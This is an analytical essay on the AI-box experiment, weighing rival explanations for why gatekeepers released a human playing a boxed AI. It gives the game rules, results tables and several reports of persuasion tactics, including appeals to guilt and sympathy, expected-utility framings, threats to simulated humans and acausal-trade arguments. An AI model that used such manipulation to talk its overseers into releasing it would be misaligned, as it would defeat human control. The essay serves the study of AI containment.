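# Why gatekeepers released the role-played AI: rival explanations of the AI-box experiment

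## The games, their rules and the claim they tested

The AI-box experiment is a two-person game played over text chat. The AI player takes the role of an artificial intelligence inside a sealed computer and tries to talk the gatekeeper, who plays its guard, into letting it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI and a research fellow at what was then the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, began the games in 2002 and played the AI in five of them. Three of his five gatekeepers let him out. The players never published the conversations, and people have argued ever since about why the three gave in.

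### Boxing and the impossibility claim

Boxing means keeping an AI safe by confining it to a system that can only exchange text with its guards. Yudkowsky's web page on the experiment opens with a short dialogue in which someone proposes sealing the AI in hardware that lets it communicate only with its original programmers, and keeping it there until they are convinced it is safe. The plan was to release the AI eventually, so a person had to decide when. Yudkowsky replied that this person is the weak point. He argued that a "transhuman" AI, meaning one that thinks faster and better than any human, would make its guard want to release it, however good the rest of the security.

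Yudkowsky had the argument many times, often on SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology. One member, Colin Hales, suggested that an AI clever enough to argue its way out would never have been confined in the first place. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) mostly agreed, but expected others to keep proposing bigger boxes, such as a whole sealed laboratory. He thought all such plans were moot if one could show that the humans cannot keep the AI in.

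People kept telling Yudkowsky that a guard can always just say no. The strict form of this answer, the impossibility claim, is that nothing even a superhuman AI said could make them release it. When another list member, Michael Wiik, called the experiment ridiculous and asked what it would prove, Yudkowsky replied that people kept telling him they could not imagine a transhuman AI convincing them against their will, and that the point was "to show that they are wrong."

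The claim has weaker and stronger versions, and Yudkowsky's first two opponents may not have held the same one. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky's essay looking back on the games, the first gatekeeper only finds it hard to imagine any words that would make him go against something he had firmly resolved. Arepo draws the same distinction in a forum post, *AI in a box* (2011), writing that the first man thought it unlikely that he would let the AI out and the second thought it impossible. Yudkowsky's real target was the step from "I can't imagine it" to "it can't happen". He wrote in 2008 that when people can think of no argument that would convince them, their brains have searched for a path and not yet found one, which doesn't mean that none exists.

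Each speaker is also making the claim about himself. One release is therefore enough to refute one speaker, so even one or two games were worth running. But the next speaker can still say that he is more resolute, as the second gatekeeper more or less did. Applying the result to a real AI then takes one more step. If a human can persuade a determined gatekeeper over chat in an evening, a superhuman AI presumably can too. A refusal is weaker evidence that a real AI could be contained, because it shows only that the gatekeeper could resist Yudkowsky.

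### One game, from invitation to result

The gatekeeper in the second game, in July 2002, was David McFadzean, whom Yudkowsky describes as better known in the community than the first gatekeeper. According to the 2008 account, McFadzean said that he remembered the earlier release but that it proved nothing, and that he was still convinced Yudkowsky could not talk him round. Yudkowsky asked whether he also believed that a transhuman AI could not do it. After some serious thought, McFadzean said he could not imagine anything even a transhuman AI could say to get out. They then agreed that Yudkowsky would pay McFadzean $20 if he kept the AI in. This payment from the AI player to an unpersuaded gatekeeper is called the handicap, and it had been $10 in the first game.

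Yudkowsky's standing invitation let the gatekeeper make any resolution he liked, as firmly and as far in advance as he liked. The two sides then met in a private channel on Internet Relay Chat, a text chat system, having agreed to talk for at least two hours. The game ran to about four hours, as Yudkowsky told the list on 8 July when he corrected a member who had admired him for succeeding in two. The gatekeeper has to listen only for the agreed two hours; after that, the AI player can continue for as long as he can persuade the gatekeeper to stay. McFadzean could therefore have stopped after two hours and kept his $20, but he chose to keep talking.

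At the end the gatekeeper announced a release, meaning that he had decided within the game to let the AI out. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a podcast conversation from sixteen years later published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), Yudkowsky recalled that both early gatekeepers sent the list the sentence "I let Eliezer out of the box." Each signed it with PGP, an encryption program that lets readers check who wrote a message. The signed messages are good evidence of who announced the releases, but they give no evidence of the gatekeepers' reasons.

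Outsiders found the result baffling. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay quotes comments from the Something Awful forums, where one reader pointed out that he could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while looking at other web pages. Another concluded that either the tests were fake or Yudkowsky had some kind of mind-control powers.

### The rules, and which games they covered

For the first two games, the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky later drew on those games to write the detailed protocol that most descriptions of the experiment rely on. He announced it to the list on 6 July 2002, in the message that started the thread (Yudkowsky, 2002, *AI-Box Experiments*).

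He adds, in the rules for the AI player, that he had voluntarily obeyed the protocol in both earlier tests. In the rules for the gatekeeper, he writes instead that he wishes he had thought to specify them earlier. So we have his word that he followed the AI player's rules before they were written down, but his first two gatekeepers had no written rules to hold him to. They had also never agreed on what a gatekeeper may do to resist.

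The main restriction on the AI player is the real-world considerations rule, which bars him from offering the gatekeeper anything outside the fiction. The AI can promise anything within the story, but the person playing it cannot offer $100 after the game, arrange for someone else to pay, or hire thugs. The handicap is meant to be the only real stake. Players have since disagreed about whether the rule also forbids pointing to real facts that the AI player does not control. The release must also be voluntary. It does not count if the gatekeeper is tricked into typing "You are out" in reply to another question, or into accepting a blueprint or an internet connection that a real AI could obviously use to escape. Within these limits, the AI player may do nearly anything and is not bound by the usual ethics of persuasion. If he telephones the gatekeeper during the game to swear that the AI is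 honest, the gatekeeper should assume the call might be another tactic.

The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the minimum time is up. He may not turn away and listen to music, threaten to destroy the hardware at the first plea for freedom, or stall by demanding things that nobody can simulate. If he asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can type that it is providing one, and the cure counts as real within the game. If he wants a week to think, the AI player can skip ahead a week. The AI player also supplies the results of any test the gatekeeper runs, including an inspection of the AI's source code. The gatekeeper decides alone and with full authority.

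The gatekeeper's freedoms offset the rules that favour the AI. He can argue logically or illogically, or simply refuse to be convinced. He does not have to care about the cure or the source code. He can also drop out of character and speak as himself about the real world, for example by saying that there is no AI and that he would like his $20. A gatekeeper who wants only to win can do so with almost no effort, which is the main reason the releases are interesting.

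Yudkowsky did not mind if the game was unfair. When Anders Sandberg, another list member, proposed running it with his role-playing group, Yudkowsky asked him to label any result as role-playing, because role-players want both sides to have a chance. He wrote that if the AI's side had turned out to have no chance in the experiment, that would have been a fair answer to the question.

The gatekeeper settles disputes about the rules, though the AI player may argue for his own reading. Yudkowsky relied on this when Wiik asked what would happen if the AI player lied about keeping to the protocol. He replied that the gatekeeper has to send the message announcing the release, so the AI player cannot profit from cheating unless the gatekeeper consents, and getting that consent "shows something in itself." Perhaps it does, but a gatekeeper who agrees to overlook a breach shows something different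 from one who is persuaded by a fictional AI.

The last rule is that, whatever the result, neither player may reveal anything about the conversation except its outcome, unless both agree. When a list member asked to see the transcripts on 9 July 2002, Yudkowsky said his main reason for refusing was that he did not want everyone to read them and decide that they would not have fallen for that. By 2018 he was describing the secrecy as part of the demonstration. He compared a guard facing a smarter mind to someone from the Middle Ages who looks at the design of an air conditioner and cannot see that it would cool a room, because it exploits laws he has never heard of. Not knowing what happened in the game is meant to let the public experience some of the same ignorance.

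Yudkowsky has revealed very little since. He wrote in 2008 that there was no clever trick, that he had not bribed the other player or otherwise broken the spirit of the experiment, and that he "just did it the hard way."

### The five games

| Game | Gatekeeper | Date | Money at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nathan Russell | March 2002 | $10 | Release |
| 2 | David McFadzean | July 2002 | $20 | Release |
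| 3 | Carl Shulman | between 2002 and 2008 | thousands of dollars | Release |
| 4 | Russell Wallace | between 2002 and 2008 | thousands of dollars | Refusal |
| 5 | D. Alex | between 2002 and 2008 | thousands of dollars | Refusal |

The last three games differed from the first two in both the stakes and the choice of opponents. In 2002 Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who seriously advocated boxing and said they could not imagine a transhuman AI persuading them. He dropped it when strangers began offering him large sums, such as $5,000, if he could get them to let him out. The gatekeeper now paid for a release, reversing the direction of the earlier bets, and Yudkowsky checked beforehand that his opponents could afford to lose. He judged that they were curious rather than sincerely convinced that persuasion was impossible, and he was tempted by the money. The experiment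 therefore tested its intended claim in two games at most, and both ended in a release. Both refusals came with thousands of dollars at stake, which is the starting point for one of the rival explanations. He stopped after the second refusal because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

Other people have played the game since. The AI boxing page on LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, mentions 26 games in which Justin Corwin played the AI. He also persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in many of them, but not all.

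### Why the explanations compete

The public therefore knows how five games ended but not why. The secrecy rule stops sceptics from reading a transcript and claiming they would have resisted, but it also stops everyone else from finding out whether there was anything to resist. Doubts began within two days of the protocol's appearance. Finney (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, greatly admired Yudkowsky's persuasive skill but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been, and suggested that third parties question them in public before the next game. Yudkowsky liked the idea and added it to his page, where he also describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence."

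Anecdotes can still be informative, but how much we can learn from these depends on what caused the releases. We can measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence should not change our confidence in the claim. Even astonishing announcements of a release would have a ratio of 1 if the gatekeepers would have made them whether or not people can hold out against a superhuman AI.

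Five explanations are in play:

- Yudkowsky really persuaded the gatekeepers, arguing as the AI within the fiction.
- The gatekeepers came from a small community that already worried about AI, and were easier to move than other people would be.
- So little hung on the result, in money or in anything else, that they had no strong reason to hold out.
- Yudkowsky made a demonstration appeal: he argued that they should announce a release because the public result would make people take AI risk seriously.
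- They played along, out of curiosity or a wish for a good game, or they reported a release that had not really happened.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same game. For example, a gatekeeper who already worries about AI is more open to a demonstration appeal, and he is more likely to give in to it when refusing would earn him only $10. Russell, McFadzean and Shulman may also have had different reasons for releasing the AI.

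## Real persuasion inside the fiction

The simplest explanation is that Yudkowsky, playing the AI, persuaded the gatekeepers by argument. He has said very little to support this. According to *Shut up and do the impossible!*, by 2008 he had given only one hint about his method, on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, after readers there voted up a thread addressed to him. The hint was his remark about doing it "the hard way". The essay adds little more than his denial of bribery.

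If Yudkowsky was telling the truth, that rules out a payment, but we still don't know what he argued. Both an appeal to the fictional guard's pity and an argument about the real world could count as "the hard way", and Yudkowsky himself judged which would have broken the spirit of the game. He rejects two popular guesses, that the AI threatened to destroy the world or offered the gatekeeper a trillion dollars, because he thinks a gatekeeper would just keep saying no to either.

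Yudkowsky's losses fit the claim that he had no trick. He writes that he made a desperate effort, lost anyway, and was wrecked for that day and the next. Someone with a method that worked on everybody would not have had that experience. In July 2002, when he had won both of his games, he told the SL4 list that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", as if people, like computers, had a password that gave full control over them. He was presumably joking, and his two later defeats make it hard to read the remark any other way.

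He argues that a person who can think of no convincing argument has only failed to find one so far. That seems right, but it shows only that persuasion was possible. Evidence of whether persuasion happens in these games, and what it is like, has to come from later players who were willing to say more.

### What later gatekeepers reported

The best-verified of the later wins dates from September 2013. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes the game, in which Tuxedage played the AI against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic. (In the other win, Tuxedage was the gatekeeper.) Both men used pseudonyms, and they were strangers when they arranged the game. SoundLogic had won all his previous games as gatekeeper. He paid $20 to play and lost another $40 by releasing the AI. All the money went to MIRI so that nobody could suspect Tuxedage of handing it back. SoundLogic played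 because he couldn't imagine what kind of argument would persuade him, and he saw this as a glaring gap in his knowledge.

Tuxedage and SoundLogic played under modified rules. Yudkowsky's version lets a gatekeeper type "k" after every message, but Tuxedage banned that, along with browsing other pages during the game. These changes help the AI player a little, though Tuxedage thought he would have beaten SoundLogic under the original rules too.

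Leotal, also known as MixedNuts, read the log afterwards and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. He had been the gatekeeper in Tuxedage's previous game as the AI and had held out for six hours. Tuxedage calls him only a "sorta independent authority", which is fair, since they came from the same chat channel. Still, if the log was faked, Leotal either joined in or was fooled. His check is much weaker evidence about why SoundLogic gave in, because he reported only on the rules and the outcome.

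SoundLogic found his opponent far more manipulative than he had expected, and most of his admiration came later, when he was less "inside" the game and could see the overall plan. When a reader asked whether he still endorsed the release, he was not completely sure and said he would be more interested in how he felt in a week or so. When asked again, he said that after "a fair bit of thought" he did not endorse it. In the comments on Tuxedage's post, he also denied that it had been a spur-of-the-moment lapse, because his state of mind had lasted quite a while, and he suggested calling it a "let the AI out of the box phase".

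Readers can follow a second case because the players published most of the conversation. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) describes playing the AI for fun, with no training in psychology, and expecting to lose. The gatekeeper, Tarwedge, was a regular text role-play partner. He put pinkgothic's chance of winning at 0% because he meant to keep the AI in by any means, and he planned to run down the clock.

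The plan nearly worked. The two had agreed on two and a half hours, and pinkgothic had said at the start that the AI would lose if it was still in the box at 19:18. Tarwedge, who hadn't thought to check the time, let it out about two minutes later. The release still counts, since he had chosen to keep talking, but he could have won by looking at a clock, so he was plainly absorbed in something else. He said afterwards that he had become preoccupied with his mistake of discussing release at all. As pinkgothic understood him, he was confused, and felt either that he had run out of arguments for keeping the AI in or that he could no longer return to them.

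The log has a gap, which the players filled from memory after Tarwedge's computer restarted. An acquaintance of pinkgothic's from the LessWrong community reviewed the game and counted it as a genuine win. Before starting, the players had agreed that the gatekeeper's character ran the project and employed competent people who trusted his judgement. The reviewer worried that this had invited Tarwedge to trust the AI's makers, though she doubted that it had decided the game. After the log was published, one commenter said that he would never have done what Tarwedge did if he were worried about the AI, a reaction Yudkowsky had predicted transcripts would get. The commenter still took the log as convincing evidence of what somebody else would do.

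*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) describes a more recent game, in which Datawitch lost to a housemate, Ra. Datawitch at first brushed off Ra's challenge, believing that losing was impossible. They played from separate rooms for about four hours, with no money at stake. Datawitch compares the experience to a social marathon and recalls lying face down on the desk afterwards until Ra knocked on the door. Datawitch found having "actually given in" hard to believe, and still felt some disbelief when writing the account. Nobody else checked this game. Datawitch had told a few friends about it in advance but had not announced it publicly, and both players kept the conversation secret.

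Some of the most useful testimony comes from gatekeepers who refused to release the AI, because they have less reason to say that the game was close. A gatekeeper who gave in may want to make his opponent sound formidable to avoid looking weak. After beating SoundLogic, Tuxedage lost two games to people who paid $300 each to play and would have paid $750 in total if they had let him out. One of them, Alexei, had called the earlier releases "weak sauce" and said that saying no isn't hard. He won, but reported that he had come close to losing a couple of times. He also concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate how persuadable one is, which is Yudkowsky's point. The second gatekeeper, who stayed anonymous, held out for five hours and thought there was a large chance that he would have given in if Tuxedage had not already published so much about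 his approach. He had wanted to show that winning was trivial, and he said that the game had proved him wrong.

Four of these gatekeepers estimated their chances before and after playing. The last two columns are about a real AI that people keep in a box to answer questions.

| Gatekeeper | Outcome | Chance of losing to this AI player, before | Chance of losing to a real boxed AI, before | Chance of losing to a real boxed AI, after |
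|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoundLogic | Release | 1%, raised to 10% on hearing about earlier games | 30% | 99–100% |
| Tarwedge | Release | 0% | 25% | 90% |
| Alexei | Refusal | 2% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Anonymous | Refusal | under 1% | 50% | over 80% |

All four gatekeepers were confident that they could hold out against the human, but only two did. Those two also concluded that they were easier to persuade than they had thought, though Alexei's view of himself had little room to change.

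The pressures in these accounts are familiar. Tarwedge's opponent appealed to his sympathy for a confined mind and his guilt at keeping it there. SoundLogic's remark about being "inside" suggests immersion, as does Tarwedge's forgetting the clock. The anonymous gatekeeper had planned not to take anything seriously, but found himself in danger once he had to think about what his opponent was saying. Fatigue probably contributed to Datawitch's decision to release the AI, and McFadzean's 2002 game also lasted about four hours. But fatigue can't be enough by itself, because Leotal and the anonymous gatekeeper played for longer than that and still refused.

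The AI players suffered too. Tuxedage disliked what he had trained himself to think of, and pinkgothic was shaking by the end. Such complaints are what one would expect if the players really spent hours trying to sway each other, though players could also fake them.

### Three things a release could express

"Persuaded" covers at least three different conditions, and the gatekeepers' reports don't all describe the same one.

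- **A changed belief.** The gatekeeper comes to think that releasing the AI is the right decision, and still thinks so when the game is over.
- **A passing state.** He wants to release the AI at the time, perhaps for a good while, and later finds that he no longer agrees with himself.
- **Giving in.** He never stops thinking that release is a mistake, but he is too tired, guilty or worn down to go on refusing.

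SoundLogic's "phase" was clearly a passing state. Datawitch's talk of having "given in", and the disbelief that followed, could describe either a passing state or giving in. Tarwedge is harder to classify. His inability to find his own arguments doesn't necessarily mean he accepted the other side's, and he may have felt obliged to agree because he had no reason to refuse. None of the three reported a lasting belief that the AI should have been freed. The lasting changes in belief were about how persuadable people are.

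Whether that matters for the impossibility claim depends on how the claim is worded. In the dialogue that opens Yudkowsky's page, the sceptic says that whatever the AI tells him, "I can always just say no." This is a claim about what he will do, so it denies all three conditions, and any voluntary release by him would refute it. Yudkowsky makes a narrower claim in reply, that the AI would make its guard want to let it out. This fits a changed belief or a passing state better than it fits a guard who opens the door while hating himself for it. In July 2002, Yudkowsky attributed a different claim to his critics, that they could imagine nothing that would *convince* them if they didn't want to be convinced. A gatekeeper who gives in without being convinced is not a counterexample to that claim.

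The strict form of the claim is about what the guard does, which is also what matters to someone designing a box. An AI gets out whether the guard is worn down or convinced, so the lack of lasting converts is no defense of the claim.

A delay might help a guard who was swayed by a temporary state of mind. If SoundLogic had needed to confirm his decision a week later, he might well have withdrawn it. pinkgothic thought that Tarwedge would make a great gatekeeper in real life, where he could step away, breathe and talk to other people. The game can't test this, because the AI player can skip over any pause the gatekeeper asks for, leaving him in the same chair and the same mood. A delay would help much less if the guard's beliefs had changed, since he would still hold the new ones a week later.

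### How far these games explain the first ones

Successes like these are uncommon in the reports. In 2013 Tuxedage said an AI win was definitely the exception, and someone replying to his post counted at least four or five published logs, all ending in refusal. Tuxedage's own record later stood at three wins and three losses. The main exception is Justin Corwin's series of 26 games, which included many releases. Refusals probably also go unreported more often than releases. In the comments on Datawitch's account, one reader who had won as the gatekeeper wondered whether people don't bother to write up a game that went as everyone expected, and another mentioned an easy win against a friend in about 2015.

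A few AI players therefore account for most of the known wins. This is some evidence for real persuasion, because if gatekeepers usually let the AI out for reasons of their own, beginners should win about as often as Yudkowsky or Corwin. Alexei thought the difference was skill, and that the other AI players he knew of had played poorly or hardly tried. But a player with a reputation may also attract gatekeepers who are eager to see what he can do, which would produce the same pattern. Tuxedage wondered whether he had won by luck, and whether his gatekeepers had praised him because they had paid a good deal of money and wanted to feel it was well spent. Pinkgothic, who won at the first attempt, attributed the win to chance and thought the delivery had been poor.

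Friendship may also have influenced some of the releases. Tarwedge and pinkgothic had role-played together for years, and Ra lived with its opponent, Datawitch, and knew Datawitch well. An AI player who knows the gatekeeper has a better idea of what will move him, and the gatekeeper may find it unpleasant to be cruel for hours to someone he likes, even in a story. pinkgothic was relieved at the release partly because it removed any need to question Tarwedge's compassion, although both were used to keeping their characters separate from themselves. Some of the sympathy that moved these gatekeepers may therefore have been for the other player. Friendship can't be the whole explanation, since SoundLogic was a stranger and released the AI, while Alexei knew Tuxedage slightly and refused.

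The weakest part of the case is the inference from later games to those of 2002. The later games show that one person, using only text and a few hours, can get another to announce a release he had been sure he would never make. That makes it more plausible that Yudkowsky did the same. But his successors knew that it had been done, some had studied earlier reports, and several played under different rules. The later games also don't show which arguments he used or whether he stayed in character.

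Their gatekeepers were different as well. Tuxedage observed that, unlike Yudkowsky, he had played people who already believed they could lose to a real AI, and he wasn't sure he had changed anything. Tarwedge also believed this, giving such an AI a one-in-four chance against him, and Datawitch had never expected to hold out against a superintelligence. So the gatekeepers who described their state of mind were not defending the strict impossibility claim. McFadzean did defend that claim, or something close to it, but he had agreed to keep his conversation secret.

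## Gatekeepers from a community already worried about AI

Most of the known gatekeepers, early and late, already spent some of their free time reading and arguing about dangerous AI. Perhaps that made them easier to persuade to release the AI than a bank clerk or a soldier would have been. If so, the three releases are evidence about a small group of enthusiasts, but not much evidence about human guards in general. This is the selection explanation, and people who offer it can mean three different things.

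The bluntest version is that the gatekeepers wanted Yudkowsky's side to win. Another is that they wanted to keep the AI in but already accepted premises that Yudkowsky would have had to argue for with a stranger, so he had less persuading to do. The last is that they were readier to act on arguments. Most people don't do something rash just because they hear a clever argument for it, but members of this community may have felt obliged to if they couldn't find the flaw.

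These versions predict different kinds of games. A partisan needs only a pretext, so he should give way fairly quickly to almost any AI player. A gatekeeper who shares the premises should be vulnerable to arguments about AI, but no more vulnerable than anyone else to guilt or flattery. Someone who acts on whatever he can't refute should lose to clever arguments on any subject and remember afterwards that he ran out of replies.

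Partisanship is the explanation that fits the reported games worst. McFadzean's game lasted about four hours with nobody else watching, and a gatekeeper who meant to lose had little reason to play that long. Agreeing with Yudkowsky about AI is also not enough to make a gatekeeper release the AI. Before he played against Tuxedage, Alexei put his chance of losing to a real boxed AI at 99%, but he still refused to release Tuxedage.

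### The mailing lists

The first two games grew out of SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had founded. The name stood for "shock level four", the top of his scale for how strange a future a person could contemplate without alarm. The four messages he linked to for the first game are all in SL4's archive. He also told the Extropians list about both games. The Extropians hoped to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind, and many of them read SL4 too.

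A subscriber to either list had probably already accepted that machines could become far cleverer than people, and that the result could be wonderful or fatal. Few other people in 2002 had thought about this. An AI player facing a stranger might have to spend the first hour discussing whether such a machine could exist and why anyone would want to release it. Yudkowsky could skip that discussion with a subscriber.

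Subscribers did not expect the releases, though. Finney wrote that he would never have believed that two hours of talk could change the minds of people who seemed so firmly committed. He also asked "just why did they want to keep the AI in the box?", a question central to the shared-premises version. Someone who thinks a superhuman AI might end death has a strong reason to let it out, which an outsider lacks. Whether such a gatekeeper refuses then depends on how well he has thought through the dangers, and he can be firmly resolved without having done so.

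By default, Yudkowsky's written protocol has the gatekeeper play someone who knows the AI project intimately and knows at least as much "Singularity theory" (theory about what happens once machines surpass human intelligence) as the person playing the role. A subscriber therefore can't play a guard who has never heard of these ideas, though the rules expressly allow him to say that he doesn't care. The first two gatekeepers had no such written rule, but it is hard to imagine two SL4 members playing the scene any other way.

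Gatekeepers also had to volunteer, which could have selected for people who were either easier or harder to persuade. One reader of *Shut up and do the impossible!* argued that anyone who volunteers after hearing about the earlier releases must trust his own judgement more than that of other people in the same position, and saw this as a weakness an AI player could exploit. Another reader felt fairly certain of failing as a gatekeeper, out of concern for an imprisoned AI, and so would never take the role. If many people feel that way, the most sympathetic members of the community never played, and the gatekeepers were harder to persuade than the rest of the community.

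### Shulman and the institute

Shulman attracts more suspicion than the other two. In a LessWrong discussion of the games, one commenter was "confused and a little suspicious" that he had let Yudkowsky out when the next two gatekeepers had not. Another, who couldn't imagine any argument that would work, wrote that if Yudkowsky persuaded someone like them, with no connection to the Singularity Institute, it would count for more than his persuading Shulman.

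In principle that is right, and some invented numbers show how much it could matter. Suppose the disputed claim is that a skilled talker can change a determined gatekeeper's mind. An unaffiliated gatekeeper releases the AI 50% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time, perhaps out of boredom, if it is false. His release then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of the claim. A loyal gatekeeper behaves the same way, except that he has a 40% chance of releasing the AI as a favour, whatever anyone says to him. His chances of releasing it are 70% if the claim is true and 43% if it is false, so the ratio drops to about 1.6. His release is much weaker evidence for the claim, even though there was a 60% chance that he would not do the favour.

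It isn't clear whether Shulman was loyal in this sense when he played. He worked for the institute as a research fellow, but his game took place before October 2008, and he may not have joined by then. *AI-Box Experiment*, a summary on a personal website, dates the large offers that led to the last three games to 2004 and 2005. Yudkowsky's essay leaves out this date, and the website is a weak source for it. If the date is roughly right, though, the affiliation that people hold against Shulman may have begun well after he released the AI.

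If Shulman joined the institute later, the case for partisanship would be weaker, but the case for shared premises would change little. People don't usually take a job at a tiny institute concerned with dangerous AI unless they already find the subject important, so he probably accepted many of its premises before he joined.

The results are at best suggestive. All three of the later games had thousands of dollars at stake, and the one release came from the gatekeeper with the closest known ties to Yudkowsky. There would be a one-in-three chance of that even if ties made no difference. Shulman attributes the different outcome to his not caring about the money.

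Shulman's later opinions also count against the idea that he simply took Yudkowsky's side. A gatekeeper who had released Yudkowsky, apparently Shulman, wrote on LessWrong that he still advocated boxing "where it makes sense", which would be odd if he had let the AI out to discredit boxing. He thought the games showed something, but not that Yudkowsky was inhumanly persuasive or that boxing wouldn't work.

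The unaffiliated commenter also wrongly assumed that outsiders could not have played. Somebody replied that the main requirement was a willingness to put up enough money. That seems to be true of the last three games, when Yudkowsky had stopped insisting on convinced opponents. A rich stranger with no interest in AI could presumably have played, but people without that interest rarely offer $5,000 for such a game.

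### Arguments that need the right listener

Readers who tried to guess what Yudkowsky had said often came up with arguments that would work only on people like themselves. In the comments on *Shut up and do the impossible!*, a reader called Jeff imagined the AI arguing that if the gatekeeper's team can build an AI now, other teams probably can too, and most of them worry much less about safety. On this argument, a carelessly built AI is probably loose already, or soon will be, and the gatekeeper can only choose whether to free a better-intentioned one to deal with it.

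Jeff said that this argument would convince him. It depends on several beliefs about how technology develops and how careless other researchers are, and a stranger could reject any of them. Even someone who accepts them all could object that the AI he is talking to may be no better than its rivals. Jeff doubted that Yudkowsky had used the argument, because Yudkowsky thought most mainstream AI research was too misguided to produce such a rival.

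Nominull, another reader, suggested telling the gatekeeper that it is good for a higher form of life to replace humanity. Nominull said this would obviously be a terrible approach with most people, but thought the gatekeepers had been AI researchers, who might be the most likely to accept it. Yudkowsky's page doesn't describe the gatekeepers as AI researchers. The suggestion is still a clear example of the kind of argument the shared-premises version requires, one that insiders would consider debatable even though it sounds mad to outsiders.

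Nominull also tried to work out the method by elimination. If Yudkowsky had a sound argument for release, he would believe it himself and wouldn't regard a persuadable guard as a problem. If he had a subtly bad one, gatekeepers who knew the field and expected trickery should have caught it, or said no when they got confused. Someone pointed out in reply that Yudkowsky had far longer to construct a bad argument than the gatekeeper had to untangle it. I find no reason in the thread to think knowing the field would make up for that difference within two hours.

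 A well-read gatekeeper might even be worse off, since he would feel that he ought to be able to answer.

The third version relies on that feeling. There are two conjectures about how the feeling might have led to a release, but no player has confirmed either.

One conjecture is that gatekeepers released the AI because they were used to deciding by expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. This method can give the wrong answer if an important outcome is left out, and in the game the AI player can choose which outcomes to mention. Suppose he says that 50 million people die every year and that he has a 10% chance of preventing it. Releasing him then seems to save an expected 5 million lives a year. But if there is also a 10% chance that he kills all six billion people alive in 2002, the expected loss is 600 million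 lives. He would need 120 years to save that many, so the gatekeeper should keep him in. A gatekeeper who counts only the outcomes the AI player mentions would wrongly release him and believe the decision was rigorous.

Some readers did think along these lines. Nominull could find only one argument that would be personally persuasive, a threat to torment a large number of simulated humans. Others in the same thread weren't persuaded. One compared it to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger extracts money by promising or threatening something so enormous that even a tiny probability of it seems to outweigh the money lost. Another said that an AI holding hostages has shown that it is dangerous, which is a reason to keep it in the box. Nominull also noted that anyone with "the smallest utilitarian bone" would put the fate of the world before the AI's rights. Utilitarian reasoning can therefore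 lead a gatekeeper to keep the AI in the box or to release it, depending on which consequences the gatekeeper considers.

The other, stranger conjecture came from a LessWrong commenter, who suspected that Shulman and others had given in to an argument about acausal trade, a proposed kind of bargain between agents who can't communicate but can predict each other. Each does its part because it expects the other, reasoning in a similar way, to do the same. A gatekeeper who took such bargains seriously, as hardly anyone outside this community would, might let the AI out because he expected some future AI to predict that choice and reward him for it.

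The dates are a problem for this guess. When a reader of Yudkowsky's essay proposed a related argument, someone replied that all the games had taken place before the public knew much about the decision theories behind that argument. This objection is strong for the games of 2002 and weaker for Shulman's, since he could have heard the ideas privately. A worse problem is that the guess fits any result, since the commenter supposed that the gatekeepers who refused had not understood the argument or had not trusted it enough.

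### Opponents on boxing, allies on risk

The natural objection is that Yudkowsky chose opponents. His stated policy required gatekeepers to advocate boxing as part of their own Singularity strategy and to make the impossibility claim or something close to it. They therefore had a public position to defend on the disputed point and would look foolish if they lost.

Yudkowsky published the policy after the second game, as his "current" one, so he may not have applied both conditions from the start. McFadzean clearly met the second condition. The policy also excluded people who already agreed with Yudkowsky about persuasion. One reader who offered him 20-to-1 odds in 2008 admitted to being an imperfect candidate because the reader thought a real transhuman AI very probably could succeed, and doubted only that Yudkowsky could.

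Yet someone who disagrees with Yudkowsky by advocating boxing almost certainly agrees with him about nearly everything else. Nobody advocates locking up a transhuman AI unless he thinks one might be built and would be dangerous if left free. People who think the subject is science fiction don't have a Singularity strategy, so they could not qualify as gatekeepers. The policy therefore admitted people who shared Yudkowsky's worry about AI, even though it excluded those who already agreed with him about boxing.

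The policy therefore answers the partisanship version well but the other two poorly. As a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, an advocate of boxing should not want boxing to look unsafe. He might come to want that during the game, and a demonstration appeal would need a listener who cared about AI risk in just this way, but Yudkowsky would first have had to convince him that boxes fail.

Yudkowsky doubted that Wallace sincerely held the impossibility claim, but Wallace wrote in the comments on *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he believed no possible entity with only ordinary information about him could persuade him to do arbitrary things over a chat channel. If he already believed this when he played, his game was a third test of something close to the impossibility claim, and Yudkowsky lost it. Wallace also said that he had taken the question of release seriously throughout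 and had never been close to agreeing. So a gatekeeper could take the AI's case seriously, as a member of this community would, and still refuse to release it.

### What happened with outsiders

One way to test this explanation is to see how people outside the community respond. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* proposes a thought experiment in which Yudkowsky is in prison and has a few hours to talk a guard into freeing him. The essay suggests that he probably couldn't, and calls it surprising that AI players seem to win about half the time.

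Most people would share that doubt, but a prison guard differs from McFadzean in much more than what he has read. Arenamontanus, a member of a role-playing forum, discusses real prisoners in Byzantine Laser's thread *The AI Box Experiment*. Many of them presumably argue for their release, and very few get out that way. Arenamontanus attributes this to the system around the guard, which punishes disloyal jailers and checks their decisions. A gatekeeper in the game has sole authority and no superiors. We therefore can't infer from prisoners' failure to talk their way out whether McFadzean gave in because of his beliefs about AI.

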